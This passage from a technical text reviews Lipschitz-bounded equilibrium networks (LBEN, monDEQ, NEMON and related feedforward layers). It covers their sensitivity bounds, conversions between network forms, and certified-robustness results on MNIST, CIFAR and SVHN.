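The first two terms add up to at least |cg|/γ, so the slope cannot exceed γ. For c = g = ψ = 1 and γ = 0.5, their sum is 2, which forces w below −1. If training raises c to 4, the sum rises to 17 and the slope stays below 0.24, less than half of γ. Lowering ψ to 1/4 reduces the sum to 8 and allows slopes up to 0.5 again. Training can therefore use d to avoid reducing sensitivity more than necessary.

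Training can use ordinary gradient descent because every choice of the free variables gives a valid W. Revay and colleagues also prove that the linear system solved to compute the gradient of the equilibrium always has a solution. On MNIST, a training epoch took 14.8 seconds for an LBEN with γ = 5, 14.4 for a monDEQ and 16.1 for an unconstrained equilibrium network.

Their supporting claim that the equilibrium minimises a strongly convex function is true only if S = 0, because the gradient of a quadratic function involves only the symmetric part of its matrix. For the two-unit network of Müller and colleagues, the function in that claim has its minimum at (0.14, 0.06), while the equilibrium is (0.1231, 0.0846). The uniqueness of the equilibrium does not depend on the claim. The contraction argument for the damped iteration still works if Λ weights the squared lengths.

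### Lowering γ

Revay and colleagues trained fully connected LBENs on MNIST with different values of γ. They then used an attack to search for each network's largest actual sensitivity, which gives a lower bound on its true Lipschitz constant. The last two columns of the table give attack accuracy at two L2 perturbation sizes.

| Network | Bound γ | Observed sensitivity | Accuracy | Size 5 | Size 10 |
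|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 239 | 97.9% | 51% | 22% |
| monDEQ | – | 7.75 | 98.0% | 44% | 11% |
| LBEN | 5 | 2.91 | 98.2% | 54% | 5% |
| LBEN | 1 | 0.865 | 97.6% | 81% | 15% |
| LBEN | 0.8 | 0.715 | 97.4% | 83% | 20% |
| LBEN | 0.4 | 0.372 | 95.6% | 84% | 35% |
| LBEN | 0.2 | 0.184 | 92.6% | 86% | 57% |

For γ of 1 or less, the observed sensitivity reaches 86% to 93% of the bound, so the bound is close to the true constant. At γ = 5 it reaches only 58%. Solving the Λ-LMI once for the trained weights might lower that bound.

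Reducing γ from 5 to 1 lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point, and reducing it to 0.2 lowers accuracy by more than five. Any classifier that satisfies the larger bound can be rescaled to satisfy the smaller one. For example, multiplying C and c by 0.04 turns a network with γ = 5 into one with γ = 0.2 that makes the same predictions, and multiplying Λ by 0.04 keeps the inequality true. All margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii τ/(√2γ) don't change. The loss of accuracy probably comes from the training objective. If the objective rewards large score differences, a network with a small γ can only produce them by keeping its decision boundaries far from the training images, which also makes the network more robust.

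The attack results are weaker evidence than the bounds because the attack takes only a single gradient step, and a stronger one could lower every figure in the last two columns. At size 10, the LBEN with γ = 5 does worse than the unconstrained network. Revay and colleagues do not report certified accuracy.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a convolutional LBEN with a bound of 2 was 77.3% accurate, compared with 80.5% for a convolutional monDEQ. The LBEN's observed sensitivity was 0.8, and the monDEQ's was 8.3. The bound is looser here, and Revay and colleagues suspect the cause is a more restrictive choice of Λ.

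### Feedforward layers in the same family

Researchers working on feedforward networks had meanwhile developed their own layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Havens and colleagues prove that several of these are special cases of the LBEN. One is the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which updates a vector h by

h ← h − 2GT⁻¹ReLU(Gᵀh + b)

where T is a positive diagonal matrix with GᵀG ⪯ T. To see why two vectors cannot move apart, let Δh be their difference before the update and Δs the difference between their ReLU outputs. The squared length of the difference after the update is at most

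‖Δh‖² − 4 Σ Δs_j((GᵀΔh)_j − Δs_j)/T_j

Every term of the sum is non-negative by the slope inequality for the ReLU. The proof is the same as the one for the Λ-LMI, with 2/T_j as the weight of unit j.

The other layers satisfy the same kind of inequality in different ways:

- The convex potential layer (CPL) is an SLL with T = ‖G‖²I.
- The almost orthogonal layer (AOL) rescales the columns of an ordinary weight matrix so that its norm is at most 1.
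- The Sandwich layer places the ReLU between two matrices that it constrains jointly.

To turn a stack of SLLs into an LBEN, Havens and colleagues collect the ReLU outputs of all layers in one vector z, as El Ghaoui and colleagues did for ordinary networks. An extra block, which uses the identity instead of the ReLU, carries the input. The matrix VᵀV then has a block 2T⁻¹(T − GᵀG)T⁻¹ for each layer, and this block is PSD exactly when the layer satisfies its own condition.

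For a monDEQ, the difficulty is keeping the constant. Any monDEQ satisfies the LBEN condition for a large enough γ, but that γ may exceed the closed-form bound and shrink the certified radii. Havens and colleagues solve this by allowing the inequality to hold without slack, which is enough if the equilibrium is already known to be unique. If the output is z itself and ‖U‖ ≤ m, the choice Ψ = ‖U‖I, S = (Bᵀ − B)/‖U‖, ν = 0 and

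VᵀV = (m/‖U‖ − ½)I + AᵀA/‖U‖ − UUᵀ/(2‖U‖²)

reproduces the monDEQ exactly, with γ = 1. For the generalised form W = I − Φ(AᵀA + Bᵀ − B + mI), where Φ is a positive diagonal matrix, they also derive a new bound of ‖Φ⁻¹U‖/m on the sensitivity of z.

These conversions let one train a network in the form that learns best, convert it to an LBEN with the same Lipschitz bound, and continue training from there.

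### Certified accuracy in the L2 norm

Havens and colleagues fine-tuned the converted networks for 40 epochs at a very small learning rate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists results for larger feedforward networks at three of the same radii. The paper's own network, also called LipNeXt, uses orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The table combines both sets of results. "Lip-monDEQ" means a monDEQ with m = 1 and ‖U‖ ≤ 1.

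| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lip-monDEQ | 88.6% | 88.6% | 85.8% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| MNIST | LBEN from Lip-monDEQ | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBEN from scratch | 45.1% | 36.1% | 27.7% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small SLL network | 65.4% | 55.5% | 45.8% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBEN from small SLL | 65.5% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
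| CIFAR-10 | Large CPL network | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Large AOL network | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Large SLL network | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LBEN from scratch | 29.2% | 17.6% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small SLL network | 39.8% | 28.8% | 20.7% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
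| CIFAR-100 | LBEN from small SLL | 40.3% | 29.1% | 20.9% | 15.3% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich network | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Large SLL network | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% | – |

The starting point affects certified accuracy far more than fine-tuning does. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, an LBEN trained from scratch certifies 36.1% of images, while one that starts from the SLL network certifies 56.2%. The SLL network itself certifies 55.5%, so fine-tuning adds 0.7 points, and it adds at most 1.7 points at the other radii. This gain may come from the 40 extra epochs of training rather than the implicit form, because the comparison doesn't include an SLL network given the same extra training.

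In the MNIST rows, both networks have the same certified accuracy at a perturbation of 36/255 as with no perturbation, but increasing the perturbation by another 36/255 lowers accuracy by two or three points. One of the two matching columns may be a misprint.

The best LBEN is 17 points behind LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. The LBEN family cannot explain the whole gap, since a large SLL network is also an LBEN and certifies 64.8%. Havens and colleagues give two practical reasons. They kept their SLL networks small because an implicit network has to solve for an equilibrium on every input. The conversion also involves inverses and square roots of convolutions, so a 3 × 3 kernel can grow as large as the image, which means going from nine weights to 1,024 on a 32 × 32 image. They added a penalty that favours small kernels, but memory requirements still kept them from trying Tiny ImageNet.

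Feedforward networks of this type have since been scaled to ImageNet. A LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, and another of the same size, trained for larger perturbations, certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1. Gao and colleagues' smoothed equilibrium network certifies 33% at a radius of 1, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

### Controlling the L-infinity constant

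An L2 bound gives only a weak guarantee against L-infinity perturbations of a large image. On CIFAR-10, covering an L-infinity radius of 8/255 requires an L2 certificate of radius 1.74. The best LBEN in the table certifies 12.3% of images at L2 radius 1, so L2 certificates from these networks can cover at most 12.3% at 8/255, while interval training reaches 35.0%.

The alternative is to constrain W in the L-infinity norm from the start. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, do this with a quantity called the matrix measure:

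μ∞(W) = the largest value over i of W_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |W_ij|

Jafarpour and colleagues call their network NEMON, for non-Euclidean monotone operator network. Its equilibrium is unique if μ∞(W) < 1, where μ∞ is the matrix measure for the L∞ norm. Unlike a norm, this measure keeps the sign of the diagonal entries of W, so strong negative feedback makes this condition easier to meet. The corresponding measure for the L2 norm is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W, and the monDEQ condition requires it to be at most 1 − m.

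The sensitivity bound follows from looking only at the unit that changes most. Suppose its output rises by D when the input changes by Δx. (If it falls, exchange the two inputs.) The ReLU never increases a change, so the quantity entering it must rise by at least D. No other unit changes by more than D, so the hidden units contribute at most μ∞(W)·D to that rise. The rest comes from UΔx. Therefore

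D ≤ ‖U‖∞‖Δx‖∞/(1 − μ∞(W))

where ‖U‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values. Multiplying by ‖C‖∞ gives an L-infinity Lipschitz bound for the scores, and the criterion 2εL < τ turns it into a certificate.

The published bound replaces μ∞(W) with zero when it is negative. The argument above shows that this is unnecessary, and it can make the bound much looser. With W = 0.1[[5, −1], [1, 5]], the bounds with and without the replacement are both 1 for the output z1 − z2 of the two-unit network. The undamped form [[−4, −1], [1, −4]] has the same equilibria but μ∞(W) = −3, so the published bound rises to 4 while the stronger one stays at 1. The true constant is 0.462, and converting the L2 bound gives 0.566, so a direct L-infinity bound isn't necessarily tighter than a converted L2 bound for a network with few inputs.

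Training again uses a free matrix, here called T:

W = T − diag(|T|1) + βI

where |T|1 lists the row sums of absolute values. This guarantees μ∞(W) ≤ β for a chosen β < 1, and every W with that property has this form. It does not fix the Lipschitz bound in advance, however, because U and C remain free. Jafarpour and colleagues therefore add a penalty on their norms, with weight λ, and compute the bound after training.

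On MNIST, with 100 hidden units, NEMON had an average best accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 97.6% for a monDEQ. A penalty of λ = 10⁻⁵ lowered NEMON's Lipschitz bound by two orders of magnitude. The CIFAR-10 constants from Jafarpour and colleagues show how much the Lipschitz bound depends on the penalty. The last column applies the criterion 2εL < τ at a radius of ε = 0.01.

| CIFAR-10 network | L-infinity Lipschitz bound | Margin needed |
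|---|---|---|
| monDEQ, converted from L2 | 5,398.2 | 108 |
| NEMON, λ = 0 | 6,044.9 | 121 |
| NEMON, λ = 10⁻⁵ | 249.2 | 5.0 |
| NEMON, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 116.1 | 2.3 |

Without the penalty, NEMON's Lipschitz bound is higher than the monDEQ's, so the condition on W alone does not give a useful certificate. The penalty may also shrink the margins, so certified accuracy is a better measure than the Lipschitz constant. Jafarpour and colleagues plot certified accuracy only up to a radius of 0.01, less than a third of the 8/255 used for interval training.

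### A Lipschitz constant for the solver

The Lipschitz constant reported for an equilibrium network sometimes measures sensitivity to the hidden state rather than to the input. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* modifies an image classifier so that, for a fixed input, applying its layer once multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most L. If L is below 1, repeatedly applying the layer converges to a unique equilibrium, and the iteration that computes gradients also converges. The modifications include normalisation that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, a ReLU with a smaller slope, and limits on the norms of the convolutions.

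| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy | Training speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original multiscale model | 93.2% | 1× |
| L = 14.43 | 93.7% | 1.28× |
| L = 1.0 | 91.4% | 3.33× |
| L = 0.03 | 90.5% | 4.75× |

The experiments measure convergence, speed and accuracy, but not robustness. A certificate would also need a bound L_x on how strongly the input affects one application of the layer. The equilibrium then moves by at most L_x/(1 − L) times the change in the input. For example, z = ReLU(0.03z + 1000x) has L = 0.03 and converges almost immediately, but its output changes about 1,031 times as fast as its input. L is still useful alongside a certificate because it bounds the error from stopping the solver early.

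### Certifying before or after training

Networks built to carry their own certificate, such as an LBEN, take far less computation to certify. Certifying an LBEN requires computing one equilibrium per image, and the output margin then gives the certified radius directly, while the Robustness Model requires solving up to nine semidefinite programs for each image and radius.

Which approach certifies more images depends on the radius. At an L2 radius of 0.1, the Robustness Model certified 99 of 100 MNIST images on an ordinarily trained monDEQ. The best MNIST network of Havens and colleagues classifies only 92.7% of images correctly even without a perturbation. (The constraint alone does not explain the lower accuracy, since the LBEN of Revay and colleagues with γ = 1 reached 97.6%.) At a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, the LBEN certifies 88.6%. On the ordinary monDEQ, the closed-form bound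 with the factor √2 can certify an image at that radius only if its margin is at least 9.3, and at most 24 of the 100 images have a margin that large. Chen and colleagues did not run the Robustness Model at such a large radius, so it might certify more of them.

Certification after training places fewer restrictions on the weights. The Robustness Model applies to any implicit network with a unique equilibrium, including one trained by someone else, although its bound may be too loose to be useful. An LBEN must either be built with the required structure from the start or be converted to it.

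On a small fully connected LBEN, one can combine the two approaches by comparing every image's margin with √2γε and then running the Robustness Model only on the images that fail this test.
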